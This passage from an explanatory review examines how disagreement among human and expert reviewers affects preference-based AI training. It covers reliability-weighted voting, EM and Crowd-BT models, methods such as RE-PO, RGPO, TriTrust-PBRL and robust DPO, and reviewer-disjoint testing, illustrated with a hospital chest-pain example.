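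Shared conditions also make a large group of raters less informative than it looks. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200, and the correlation between raters in a cluster is 0.1. All 1,000 together provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

The proposed audit looks for changes in labels over a work session or after a run of distressing material. If preferences stay stable after the auditor accounts for topic, model version and changes to the instructions, the hypothesis becomes less likely. The audit also tests finished models on 200 prompts, a quarter of them neutral. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters reward immediate, unconditional reassurance, so an affected model should offer more of it to people in distress but not to people asking factual questions. That pattern could have other causes, such as a company's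 deliberate design choices, so outputs alone can't show that the raters' state was responsible.

So far this hypothesis has no direct evidence from preference labelling. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderators, and the numbers in the illustrations are assumptions. Hospitals may be a good place to test the hypothesis, because they already record when each physician was working and how crowded the department was.

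### Experts with different standards

Some disagreement among experts doesn't look like error. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages. They trained together for 90 minutes, then scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors. Only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the responses. The rest came from the raters and from measurement error. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide than about those on attention-deficit disorder, where the stakes are lower.

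The psychiatrists disagreed most clearly over how well a response stated the limits of AI. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Psychiatrist A gave 170 responses a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews afterwards, C said they gave high marks only when a response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

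Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that averaging their scores produces a standard none of them holds. They're clearly right to rule out carelessness for this factor, but much of the gap in scores would probably close if the instructions specified whether a reminder was required. The psychiatrists could still disagree about whether to require one, but the developers would have to decide that openly instead of leaving it to an average. The paper also describes its harm scale inconsistently, once with 5 as the best score and once with 5 as the most harmful, which makes it hard to check how coherent C's ratings are overall.

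Asking experts for their rules may not settle the question either. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts, three from language technology research and six from the IT industry. The experts scored business proposals that had been generated from patents. The six scoring dimensions included technical validity, market size and innovativeness. The experts also filled in a questionnaire about their background, scoring criteria and reasons for some of their scores. The researchers then tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduce each expert's exact scores.

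Before any adaptation, the model matched one expert 34% of the time and another only 2%. With the best method for each expert, accuracy ranged from 23% to 46%. These figures compare each expert with the model, not with the other experts, but the wide spread suggests that the experts used quite different standards. Accuracy also varied greatly by dimension. In tests of model editing, which changes selected parameters directly, it averaged 36% for technical validity and 4% for innovativeness.

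Adding the experts' own criteria lowered the edited model's accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 percentage points, compared with editing that used only an expert's background. Lin and colleagues suggest that much expert judgement is tacit, and that the experts, who filled in the questionnaire after scoring, may have been rationalising. The editing method may also handle longer descriptions badly, which the study can't rule out because it tried only one such method on one model.

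The experts' standards also seem to have changed over time. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest differed by one point. The sample may have been as small as eight scores, since 37.5% is three out of eight, so this is weak evidence of how much experts' standards change in general.

Differences of taste are also common among ordinary annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets of chatbot comparisons. After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, the researchers found that annotators disagreed about the better response on 39% and 24% of pairs. They read samples of the disputed pairs and coded the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair. Length was a factor in 38% and 44% of these pairs, an unclear request in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses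 in only 14% and 24%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotator error. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred the causes from the texts instead of asking the annotators. Two responses almost always differ in length or format, so a careless label could easily look like a matter of taste. They also found that standard reward models scored disputed pairs almost as decisively as agreed ones, so the scores used to train a policy contain little sign that people disagreed.

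### Which disagreements should developers remove?

Treating disagreement as noise makes sense when a question has a right answer and reviewers err independently. If five physicians are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 94% of the time. It also makes sense when reviewers are supposed to apply someone else's standard. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI hired labellers for InstructGPT to extend its researchers' own preferences, and tended to reject candidates who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. For that purpose, labels that reflected a labeller's own differing values were errors.

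That approach is harder to defend when developers hire experts for their own judgement. It can also fail when there is a right answer, because only a minority may see it. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) points out that wide disagreement can indicate a safety hazard that only some experts caught. If one of the hospital's five physicians notices a dangerous drug interaction, a majority vote would discard the most valuable label.

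No single way of handling disagreement suits every question. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) separates criteria for judging AI-written clinical notes by whether disagreement signals an error. If reviewers disagree about whether a note kept an emergency instruction, one of them has made an error that they should resolve. Clinicians can reasonably differ on whether a note is complete enough, so that disagreement is worth keeping. Some questions fall in between. In one audit of 124 urology consultations, three academic urologists working from the same guidelines and transcripts reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist served as the reference.

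Developers can learn more about why experts disagree on a case by asking them again under different conditions. If a physician changes their answer on seeing the same record again, the first label was at least partly occasion noise. If two physicians agree once they learn that the patient lives alone, they had probably made different assumptions about the patient's living situation. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists labelled the same 50 cancer cases and differed on 16. In seven of those 16, clinical information was missing and one oncologist applied the study's definitions strictly. Supplying the information or clarifying the definitions might settle such cases without changing either oncologist's clinical views. If physicians still disagree when each is consistent, fully informed and answering the same question, they are more likely to differ in professional judgement.

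A consistent judgement can still be wrong, however, and later outcomes can test it. Coussens and Ly found no lower mortality among the patients of physicians who admitted more often. Those patients, once admitted, were also more likely to leave within 24 hours. This happened in 31.0% of chest-pain admissions by physicians at the 90th percentile of admission rates, against 24.8% at the 10th. The less cautious physicians weren't just postponing care, since their chest-pain patients spent an average of 1.54 days in hospital over the next 30 days, compared with 1.96 for the more cautious physicians' patients. If B admits patients because B believes it saves lives, these results count against B's judgement. B may instead admit them because even a very small chance of sending home someone with a heart attack seems unacceptable. Outcome data can then show how small that chance is, but the hospital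 still has to decide how much risk to accept.

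## How can conflicting judgements be combined into one training signal?

Some of the physicians' labels will conflict even after the hospital has repeated its questions and filled in missing information. Developers need a training target for each pair of options, and a majority vote is the simplest way to get one. If three of the five physicians prefer observation for a patient and two prefer admission, developers can record observation as better and train on that label.

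The vote discards the size of the majority. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that standard DPO pushes the policy to separate the options just as hard after a 3–2 vote as after a 5–0 vote. The vote also discards who was on each side, which matters if some physicians judge these patients more accurately than others.

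### Weighting votes by reliability

Assume that each reviewer has a fixed probability q of choosing the right option, whichever option that is, and that reviewers make their mistakes independently. Before anyone votes, admission and observation are equally likely to be right. A vote for admission is q/(1 − q) times as likely if admission is right as it is if observation is right, so it multiplies the odds in favour of admission by that ratio. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum, which makes this a weighted vote. Each reviewer's weight is

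log(q / (1 − q))

Suppose physician A is right 90% of the time and says admit, while D and E are each right 60% of the time and say observe. A's vote multiplies the odds of admission by 9, and the other two votes each divide them by 1.5. The odds are then 9/2.25, or 4 to 1, so admission is right with probability 0.8. A simple majority would have chosen observation. A's vote has a weight of 2.20 and the other two have weights of 0.41 each, so it would take six reviewers like D and E to outvote A.

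A reviewer who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the other option.

The formula depends heavily on independence. If D and E trained under the same consultant and always give the same answer, E's vote adds nothing to D's, and the probability that admission is right rises to 0.86. The formula also assumes that a physician is equally reliable with every patient, which is rarely true.

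### Estimating reliability without an answer key

The hospital could count each physician's mistakes if it knew the right answers, and it could infer the right answers if it knew how reliable the physicians were. Expectation-maximisation (EM) estimates the answers and the reliabilities together when neither is known. It starts with a guess about reliability, uses it to work out how likely each answer is to be right, updates the reliabilities from those probabilities, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much. Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene applied EM to observers' errors in 1979.

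Suppose A, D and E each label the same ten patients, and the hospital doesn't know how reliable they are. All three agree on six patients. On the other four, D and E agree with each other and A differs. EM might start by assuming that everyone is right 70% of the time. Then a unanimous answer is right with probability 0.93, and D and E are right with probability 0.70 when A differs. D's expected score is 6 × 0.93 + 4 × 0.70, or about 8.4 out of 10, while A's is 6 × 0.93 + 4 × 0.30, or about 6.8. EM then uses these scores as its new estimates of reliability.

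| Round | Chance that D and E are right when A differs | Reliability of D and E | Reliability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Final | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The procedure ends by rating D and E as perfect, although the only evidence is that they agree with each other. Agreement is a good guide to accuracy, and EM works well, when there are many reviewers, most of them are better than chance, and their mistakes are independent. The labels alone don't show whether those conditions hold.

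In this form EM treats every patient separately, so it can't score a new one. Crowd Bradley–Terry models fix this by giving each option a score and each reviewer a reliability. Write σ for the logistic function and Δ for the score of option 1 minus the score of option 2. In Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, the chance that a reviewer prefers option 1 is

q·σ(Δ) + (1 − q)·σ(−Δ)

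Crowd-BT assumes that a reviewer reports the ordinary Bradley–Terry judgement with probability q and the reverse otherwise. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, compare this with σ(αΔ), which multiplies the score gap Δ by a number α for each reviewer. With q = 0.9 and α = 0.78, both formulas give about a 68% chance of preferring an option that scores 1 point higher. At a gap of 5 points, Crowd-BT gives 89% and the alternative gives 98%. Crowd-BT therefore suits slips that are just as likely in easy cases, such as clicking the wrong button, while the alternative suits a reviewer who struggles with fine distinctions but rarely misses an obvious case.

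### Carrying reliability into policy training

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the Crowd-BT formula to the policy itself. It uses the preference that the policy implies, as DPO does, instead of a fixed score for each option. For each batch of labels, RE-PO computes the probability w that each label is correct, given the annotator's current reliability and the policy's current preference. It then trains the policy towards the label with weight w and towards the opposite label with weight 1 − w. Finally, it moves each annotator's reliability part of the way towards the average w of their labels in that batch.

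When training starts, the policy is the same as its reference and implies no preference, so a label from an annotator with reliability 0.9 has w = 0.9. Suppose the policy later implies a 95% preference for admission, and the same annotator marks observation as better. Then w is only 0.32, and training pushes the policy further towards admission than towards observation.

Overruling the expert is the right response to a slip, but RE-PO would also do so when the policy is confidently wrong, which is when expert feedback is most valuable. Cao and colleagues prove that the method recovers each annotator's true reliability if the policy's preferences already match the true ones exactly. They acknowledge that it might fail if the starting policy were badly wrong.

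Their main test used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model compares a policy's answers with reference answers. Mistral 7B's length-adjusted win rate was 28.5% with DPO and 35.5% with RE-PO, and Llama 3 8B's was 40.8% with DPO and 44.1% with RE-PO. The training data did not identify the annotators, so the researchers treated all the labels as coming from one person. The gains therefore can't have come from telling good annotators from bad ones. Mistral's 35.5% also depended on setting the initial reliability to 0.9, since settings of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 all gave about 31%.

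MultiPref is a better test of weighting by reviewer because its labels come from 227 identified people. RE-PO raised the win rate on MultiPref from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama 3, though part of the gain may again come from correcting individual labels.

Huang and colleagues' method, RGPO, settles the labels before policy training begins, so the policy doesn't affect which labels count. It needs several people to judge each comparison. For each annotator, EM estimates how often they answer "option 1", "tie" or "option 2" when each of those is the true answer. This separates someone who often declines to choose from someone who often chooses wrongly. RGPO drops the pairs whose most likely answer is a tie and weights the rest according to how strongly the reliable annotators agree.

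If the annotators are equally reliable, a 5–0 vote has an agreement score of 1 and a 3–2 vote has 0.03. RGPO then compresses these scores into training weights of about 0.88 and 0.51, so a narrow vote still counts more than half as much as a unanimous one. The compression seems to matter, since Llama 3 8B did no better than with ordinary DPO when Huang and colleagues used the raw agreement scores as weights.

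Training on MultiPref using RGPO with the compressed weights raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%. Most of the gain came from estimating the labels. Without that step the win rate was 35.8%, and without the agreement weights it was 37.5%. Estimating the labels also raised the share of pairs classed as ties from 12% to 29%, so RGPO trains on fewer pairs.

It isn't clear how much it helped to know which reviewer gave each label. A second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each annotation's position in the list instead, and the win rate still rose from 28.8% to 31.8%. They argue that the positions capture real differences in how people annotated. Another explanation is that dropping doubtful pairs helps regardless of who labelled them. Knowing the reviewer may also add little when reviewers differ little on average,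 as in HealthBench, where differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in labels.

Both studies used human labels from MultiPref, whose annotators included some domain experts. But language models judged the trained policies, so neither study shows that qualified reviewers would prefer them.

### Inverting an expert's labels

In the voting formula, a reviewer who is usually wrong gets a negative weight. Hosseini and colleagues build the same idea into reward learning with a method called TriTrust-PBRL. Each expert has a trust value α, which multiplies the reward gap between two options as in σ(αΔ). If the reward model scores admission 1 point above observation, an expert with α = 1 should prefer admission 73% of the time. An expert with α = 0 should prefer it 50% of the time, and one with α = −1 should prefer it 27% of the time. The method learns the rewards and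 the trust values together:

1. The reward model starts by giving every option the same score, and every expert starts with the same trust.
2. The first update is therefore an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, and the scores move in the direction that most labels favour.
3. Once the scores differ, labels that agree with them raise an expert's trust and labels that conflict with them lower it. Labels on pairs with a large score gap have more effect.
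4. The new trust values change the next reward update. The reward model follows the labels of an expert with positive trust, nearly ignores those of an expert with trust near zero, and learns the reverse of the labels of an expert with negative trust.

The researchers also divide all the trust values by the largest absolute value among them, because a consistent expert's trust could otherwise grow without limit.

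The labels depend only on the product of trust and reward gap. For example, admission might score 1 point above observation, with three experts having a trust of 1 and a fourth having −1. If observation instead scores 1 point higher, the three experts have −1 and the fourth has 1, every product stays the same. Both versions therefore predict the same labels, and no amount of this data can show which is right. A policy trained on the wrong version would learn to do the opposite of what it should.

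TriTrust-PBRL resolves this through its starting point. The first update treats all experts alike, so the larger side determines the direction of the scores, and the trust values then reinforce it. Hosseini and colleagues tested this 200 times for each mix of four simulated experts, comparing it with a reward model that starts with large random scores. The table shows how often the learned rewards pointed in the right direction.

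| Simulated experts | Start from equal scores | Start from large random scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 answering at random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 inverted | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 inverted | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten experts, the method chose the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered those who gave inverted answers. Experts who answered at random made little difference.

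The researchers then trained policies on simulated robot tasks. One task was to sweep an object into a hole, with feedback from three reliable experts and one inverted one. The policy reached about 85% success, compared with 100% for a policy trained on the true reward. A standard method that trusts all experts equally stayed near zero. The advantage over the standard method was smaller when the fourth expert answered at random instead. On a walking task with 500 comparisons, the policy scored 533 with two reliable experts, two random ones and one inverted one, but 263 when a third random expert replaced the inverted one. A consistently wrong expert's labels are more useful than random ones once the method has identified that expert.

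All of these experts were simulated by a program that labelled the pairs using the task's true reward. The inverted expert's preferences always opposed that reward, but real specialists are probably almost never wrong so consistently. They are more likely to be wrong about some cases and right about others, which a single trust value can't represent.

The method could go wrong on the hospital's chest-pain labels. Physician B supplied 60 of the 100 and preferred admission in 80% of them, while the other four physicians preferred it in 30% of theirs. If developers sample comparisons in proportion to how many each physician supplied, the first update favours admission. B's trust stays positive, but the other four physicians' trust turns negative, so the method treats their votes for observation as evidence for admission. If developers sample each physician equally often, the first update favours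 observation and the method inverts B's votes instead. Either way, it reverses judgements that may only reflect a different view of acceptable risk. Hosseini and colleagues warn that inversion could override valid minority preferences when people don't share an underlying objective.

### Correcting labels without reviewer identities

Many datasets don't record who gave each label, so developers can't estimate anyone's reliability. They can still correct for errors if they know roughly what fraction ε of the labels is reversed.

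In DPO, the policy's implied score for the preferred option minus its implied score for the other is the margin, m. The loss for the pair, which training tries to reduce, is

ℓ(m) = −log σ(m)

At a margin of 1, the loss is ℓ(1) = 0.313 if the label is correct and ℓ(−1) = 1.313 if it has been reversed. Reversing 10% of the labels raises the average loss at this margin from 0.313 to 0.413, and training to reduce the extra loss moves the policy towards the errors.

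One common response, conservative DPO, uses the loss (1 − ε)·ℓ(m) + ε·ℓ(−m), which mixes in some of the loss for the opposite label. This discourages the policy from becoming too confident in any one label. But *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) notes that the resulting loss is biased. In the example it averages 0.493, which is further from the clean value than the uncorrected loss is.

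Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan removed the bias in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) by subtracting the opposite loss and rescaling:

[(1 − ε)·ℓ(m) − ε·ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.1 and a margin of 1, this is (0.9 × 0.313 − 0.1 × 1.313) / 0.8 = 0.188 for a correct label and 1.438 for a reversed one. Since 90% of labels are correct, the average is 0.9 × 0.188 + 0.1 × 1.438 = 0.313, which equals the clean loss.

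The correction works on average but leaves each wrong label in place. It also gives individual labels more influence. Under ordinary DPO, a label's influence approaches zero as the policy comes to agree with it. Under robust DPO with ε = 0.1, it never falls below 0.125, an eighth of the maximum under ordinary DPO. This may be one reason why the method's results vary. With 30% of labels deliberately reversed, robust DPO raised the win rate of LLaMA 2 7B from 56.8% to 62.1% in *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026). In Cao and colleagues' main comparison, which reversed no labels, it lowered the win rate of Llama 3 8B from 40.8% to 37.3%. The method seems to help when errors are frequent and random, as it assumes, and developers know the error rate.

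### Errors that cluster in hard cases

Reviewers make more mistakes when the options are close or the patient is unusual, and a single error rate can't capture this. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 labels, of which 100 are wrong, so ε is 0.1. All the errors fall among 150 patients with an unusual presentation, so only a third of the labels for these patients favour the better option. Robust DPO fits a preference of (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε), where p is the share of labels favouring an option. With p = 1/3, the fitted preference for the better option is 29%, lower than the 33% in the labels. The correction therefore makes the policy slightly more confident in the wrong option for these patients, even though ε is correct for the dataset as a whole.

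Zhu and colleagues model errors that depend on the case by making wrong labels less likely as the true score gap grows. In one version, a label is wrong 45% of the time when the gap is 0.2 and 5% of the time when it is 3. They show that a label does the most damage when it is likely to be wrong and training on it would change the policy a lot. The ideal weight for a label shrinks as the product of its error probability and the size of that change grows.

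Developers don't know how likely each label is to be wrong, so PORT uses a stand-in. It ranks all the tokens (words or parts of words) in a batch by the probability the policy gives them, and lowers the weight wherever a token in the rejected answer ranks above the corresponding token in the preferred one. The stand-in has a correlation of only 0.45 with the quantity it replaces. Still, in a test on dialogues with simulated errors concentrated in close cases, PORT's answers won 62.5% of comparisons, compared with 58.5% for the next-best method and 53.5% for DPO.

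Using PORT on expert corrections is a problem because the token probabilities come from the policy that the experts are trying to correct. A confident mistake by the policy contains high-probability tokens, so PORT would give less weight to the expert's rejection of it. The effect is limited, since the weights range only from about 1.1 to 2.0 with the published settings. Zhu and colleagues' proof that reweighting helps with errors of this kind also requires the labels to be noisier than the policy's predictions, which may not be true when a good specialist corrects a weak policy.

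*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each rating with the ratings of similar cases. Its method, SelectiveRM, uses optimal transport, which matches two sets of items so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. One set pairs the cases with their human ratings, and the other pairs the same cases with the reward model's predicted ratings. The mismatch is larger if the texts differ in meaning or the ratings disagree. Ordinary optimal transport has to match everything, including the errors, but SelectiveRM matches only a chosen fraction and trains on those matches, which leaves out the ratings that fit worst with their neighbours.

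If 19 of 20 very similar chest-pain patients have a label favouring observation and one has a label favouring discharge, the odd label would probably go unmatched. This helps if physician C gave that label by mistake at the end of a night shift. But a correct label based on a dangerous drug interaction that a physician noticed in one patient would also differ from its neighbours, so SelectiveRM might discard it too. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on correct labels being more consistent across similar cases than wrong ones.

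The researchers tested SelectiveRM by reversing labels in three existing datasets and measuring how well the reward model predicted the original labels. On HelpSteer, the mean squared error was 0.083 with ordinary training, 0.066 with the best earlier method and 0.063 with SelectiveRM. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the errors were 0.089, 0.062 and 0.057. SelectiveRM worked best when the fraction it kept was about one minus the error rate. The researchers knew the error rate because they had added the errors, but a hospital would have to estimate it and might easily count reasonable disagreement as error.

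### One reward or several

RE-PO, RGPO and TriTrust-PBRL all assume that one correct ranking underlies the labels. Huang and colleagues soften this assumption by describing the hidden preference as a statistical summary of different opinions, but their method still trains the policy in a single direction on each pair it keeps. Assuming one correct ranking is reasonable when a physician has missed a blood test, but it's hard to defend for the psychiatrists who scored the same responses differently because they disagreed about how clearly an AI must state its limits. With two such psychiatrists and a third rater, EM would favour whichever psychiatrist the third rater happened to agree with more often.

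Developers can avoid choosing between conflicting judgements at this stage by learning several reward models. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe each reviewer's reward as a sum of shared features with personal weights. In the hospital, the features might include the risk of a missed heart attack and the harm of a needless stay, and B would put more weight on the missed heart attack. Developers learn the features from everyone's labels, so each physician only has to supply enough labels to fit a few personal weights. If even that is too many, developers can group similar reviewers and fit one model per group. Larger groups provide more data for each model but hide more of the differences between their members.

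There is some evidence that a single reward model performs less well as the pool of reviewers grows. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with four scoring components on comparisons of simulated robot movements labelled by 100 crowd workers. A learned router weighted the components for each movement. On locomotion tasks, policies trained with this model scored 84.3 on average, compared with 77.4 for policies trained with an otherwise identical one-component model. The gap was negligible with labels from only ten people. On a door-opening task, where Yuan and colleagues think the annotators shared one clear criterion, the one-component model did better, with 80.8% success against 74.7%.

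However, the router in PrefMoE uses only the movement, not who is judging it, so the model gives a movement one score even when two people disagree about it. The experiment supports using a more flexible reward model for varied labels, but it doesn't test whether keeping a separate reward for each person leads to better decisions.

The main objection to separate rewards is that a deployed policy still has to choose a single action, such as one recommendation for a patient with chest pain. Giving each physician a personal version of the policy would avoid choosing between the rewards, but a patient's treatment would then depend even more on who was on shift. Personal rewards make more sense for tasks like drafting a physician's emails, where the reviewer is also the person affected by the result.

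So the hospital needs a rule for combining the rewards, and the choice of rule can decide the outcome. In the chest-pain example, B's choices imply a score gap of 1.39 in favour of admission, while those of the other four physicians each imply a gap of 0.85 in favour of observation. Averaging the five favours observation by 0.40. A rule that minimises the largest loss to any one physician favours admission, because observation gives B a loss of 1.39, while admission gives each of the others a loss of only 0.85. Neither result is an error, but the second rule has a weakness here, because a large gap in a Bradley–Terry model means that a physician chooses consistently, not that they care more about the outcome.

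Reviewers can also report a distribution instead of a single choice. Park and colleagues let each person spread probability over the options, for example 0.6 on observation, 0.3 on admission and 0.1 on discharge. This records how close a decision was, but it makes the result easier to manipulate. Suppose B thinks admission deserves 0.6 and the other four reviewers think it deserves 0.2. If everyone reports honestly, the average is 0.28. If B reports 1.0 instead, the average rises to 0.36, which is closer to B's real opinion. Park and colleagues adapt ideas from auction theory to design a charge that makes honest reporting each person's best strategy. They prove this assuming that reviewers care only about the charge and how far the combined opinion is from their own. A hospital would also need an acceptable way to impose the charge on its physicians.

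Keeping the separate judgements is useful even if the policy makes one recommendation. The hospital can change its rule without collecting new labels. The policy can also present two options when the physicians are split, instead of showing the same confidence as after a unanimous vote.

### When agreement is mistaken for competence

Any method that estimates reliability only from agreement will rate reviewers as more reliable when they share the majority's mistakes. The estimates of clinician capability in the heart-failure example were circular in the same way. The risk is greatest when reviewers have the same training or follow the same outdated protocol, or when the dissenter knows something the others don't. A low score can also reflect a lack of data. Huang and colleagues found that the annotators with the lowest estimated reliability had mostly labelled very few comparisons, so a new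 physician could get a low score after a week at the hospital.

The hospital can check by finding some answers that don't come from the vote, such as later test results or a review by outside specialists with the full record. In the example with ten patients, EM rated D and E as perfect and A as right 60% of the time. Suppose follow-up shows that A was right about three of the four disputed patients, and that the six unanimous answers were correct. Then A was right about nine of the ten patients, and D and E were each right about seven. With those reliabilities, A's vote outweighs D's and E's combined.

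Hosseini and colleagues suggest a similar use of outside evidence to determine the direction of the rewards. A few trustworthy answers should be enough for that, since there are only two possible directions. Estimating each physician's reliability takes many more. With 50 checked patients and a true reliability of 80%, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Most of the checks should go to patients on whom the physicians disagreed, because checking a unanimous answer can't show who is more reliable.

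## How can a model be kept from learning its reviewers instead of the task?

Checking physicians' answers against outcomes can expose mistakes, but a policy can also go wrong by learning careful, consistent judgements from too few people. Reviewer overfitting occurs when a model learns the habits of the particular reviewers in its training data and therefore does worse by the standards of other qualified experts. If a policy learns physician B's readiness to admit patients, B will consider it accurate, but most of B's colleagues will consider it wrong.

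### How habits get into the model

The risk is greatest when there are few reviewers and one of them does most of the work. If reviewer j supplies a share wⱼ of the labels, the effective number of reviewers is

1 / Σwⱼ²

The effective number of physicians is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares of the labels, a formula that comes from the variance of a weighted average. Five physicians who each supply a fifth of the labels give 1/(5 × 0.04) = 5. In the chest-pain data, physician B supplied 60% of the labels and the other four supplied 10% each, which gives 1/(0.36 + 4 × 0.01) = 2.5. The pooled labels therefore represent physicians in general about as well as labels from 2.5 equally active physicians would.

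Collecting more labels from the same people doesn't help much. If physicians' admission rates for chest pain roughly follow a bell curve, the spread that Coussens and Ly found implies a standard deviation between physicians of about 9.4 percentage points. If the hospital's reviewers vary as much, an estimate of the typical physician's admission rate from 10,000 labels spread evenly over five physicians would still have a standard error of 4.2 points, nearly all of it due to which five took part. Spreading the same number of labels evenly over 100 physicians would reduce the standard error to 1.1 points.

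Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, prove something similar for reward models. Suppose m raters each give n labels. Their bound on the gap between a model's error on the training data and its error across the whole population is, for large m, roughly proportional to

√((V_between + V_within/n) / m)

Here V_between measures how much the model's average error varies from one rater to another, and V_within measures how much the error varies for a single rater. Raising n reduces only the second term. For a fixed number of labels, the bound is lowest when every label comes from a different rater. Few hospitals could recruit that many physicians, and one label per physician would not be enough to identify any physician's habits.

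The way a hospital assigns cases can also make a reviewer's habit impossible to detect. Suppose B judges only patients with kidney disease, no other reviewer judges such patients, and B prefers admission for 80% of them. These patients may need admission more often, or B may favor admission more than other reviewers do. More labels from B can't settle which, because both explanations fit them equally well.

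A model can learn B's habits even if B's name isn't in the data. If B works nights, the arrival time indicates which decisions were B's, and the policy can learn to admit people who arrive at night. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) showed that language models can pick up clues like this. The study used three datasets of questions written by crowd workers: OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On CommonsenseQA, a model that saw only the text recognised the five most productive writers with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91. (An F1 score combines missed and false identifications, and 1 is perfect.) Telling a model who wrote each question also raised its accuracy on all three datasets, by 1.6 to 4.2 points, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance.

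### Testing on new reviewers

Developers often test a model on a random sample of labels held out of training. B then supplies about 60% of the test labels too, so B's habits count as correct answers. A model that always favours admission agrees with 60 of the 100 chest-pain labels, while one that infers which patients B judged and favours admission only for them agrees with 76.

A reviewer-disjoint test keeps all of a reviewer's labels on one side of the split. Suppose the hospital holds out each of its five physicians in turn, training on the other four, and uses a simple model that predicts the majority label in its training data. When B is held out, the model predicts observation and matches 20% of B's labels. When any other physician is held out, B's labels still outweigh the rest, so the model predicts admission and matches 30% of the held-out physician's labels. The average match is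 28%, compared with 60% on the random split.

The test patients should also be new, because otherwise the model may have learned a patient's answer from another physician's label. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) handles this by splitting both users and response pairs between training and test sets.

The reviewer-disjoint test comes from Geva and colleagues, who removed groups of five annotators from the training data, tested on those annotators' questions, and compared the results with random splits of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups, by 12 to 23 points. It fell for only two of the five groups on CommonsenseQA and three of the five on MNLI, where the largest fall was 4.6 points.

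Accuracy might fall only because the missing annotators wrote harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues held out some of the most productive annotators one at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of each person's questions back into training. Accuracy on that person's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the questions weren't inherently too hard. It barely changed on MNLI, which has far more examples, divided more evenly among annotators. The researchers therefore found clear annotator bias in two of the three datasets.

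These annotators wrote the questions as well as the answers, which leaves many more traces of the annotator than a physician's choice between two options. Even for written questions, the effect isn't always large. *Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022), which collected 1,225 reading questions from 73 people, reports replicating the earlier result. But in six of its seven comparisons, splitting the data by annotator instead of at random changed accuracy by less than a point. The choice of annotators for the training data mattered more. A model trained on the people who took the most shortcuts, by an overall measure, reached 83.4% accuracy, compared with 86.9% for one trained on randomly chosen people.

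OpenAI tested InstructGPT's reward models on labellers whose preferences had been left out of training. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), it divided labellers from a team of about 40 contractors into five groups, trained on four groups and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the held-out group's preferences, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training set. The drop is small, especially since the labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. But OpenAI had selected these labellers with the same screening test and given them the same instructions, so the result may not extend to people with different training.

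Tests of reward models on unseen reviewers are still scarce, and most of those from 2025 and 2026 are about personalisation. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) keeps real users separate, with 280 for training and 378 for testing in one dataset, but its aim is to personalise the reward. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) and *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) use a few comparisons from each unseen user to adapt the model to that person. This shows how quickly a model can learn someone's preferences, but the hospital needs to know whether physicians who had no part in the training would accept the recommendations without that adaptation.

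Other tests use simulated people. Barreto and colleagues tested on 500 held-out users, using a program to assign each one likes and dislikes for 13 features of a text, such as its length. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* used GPT-4o to play users based on real people's profiles. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated users with real ones and found that the simulated users were far more alike and predicted individual judgements much less well than people's own repeated answers did. A model that does well on simulated users could therefore still do badly with a new physician.

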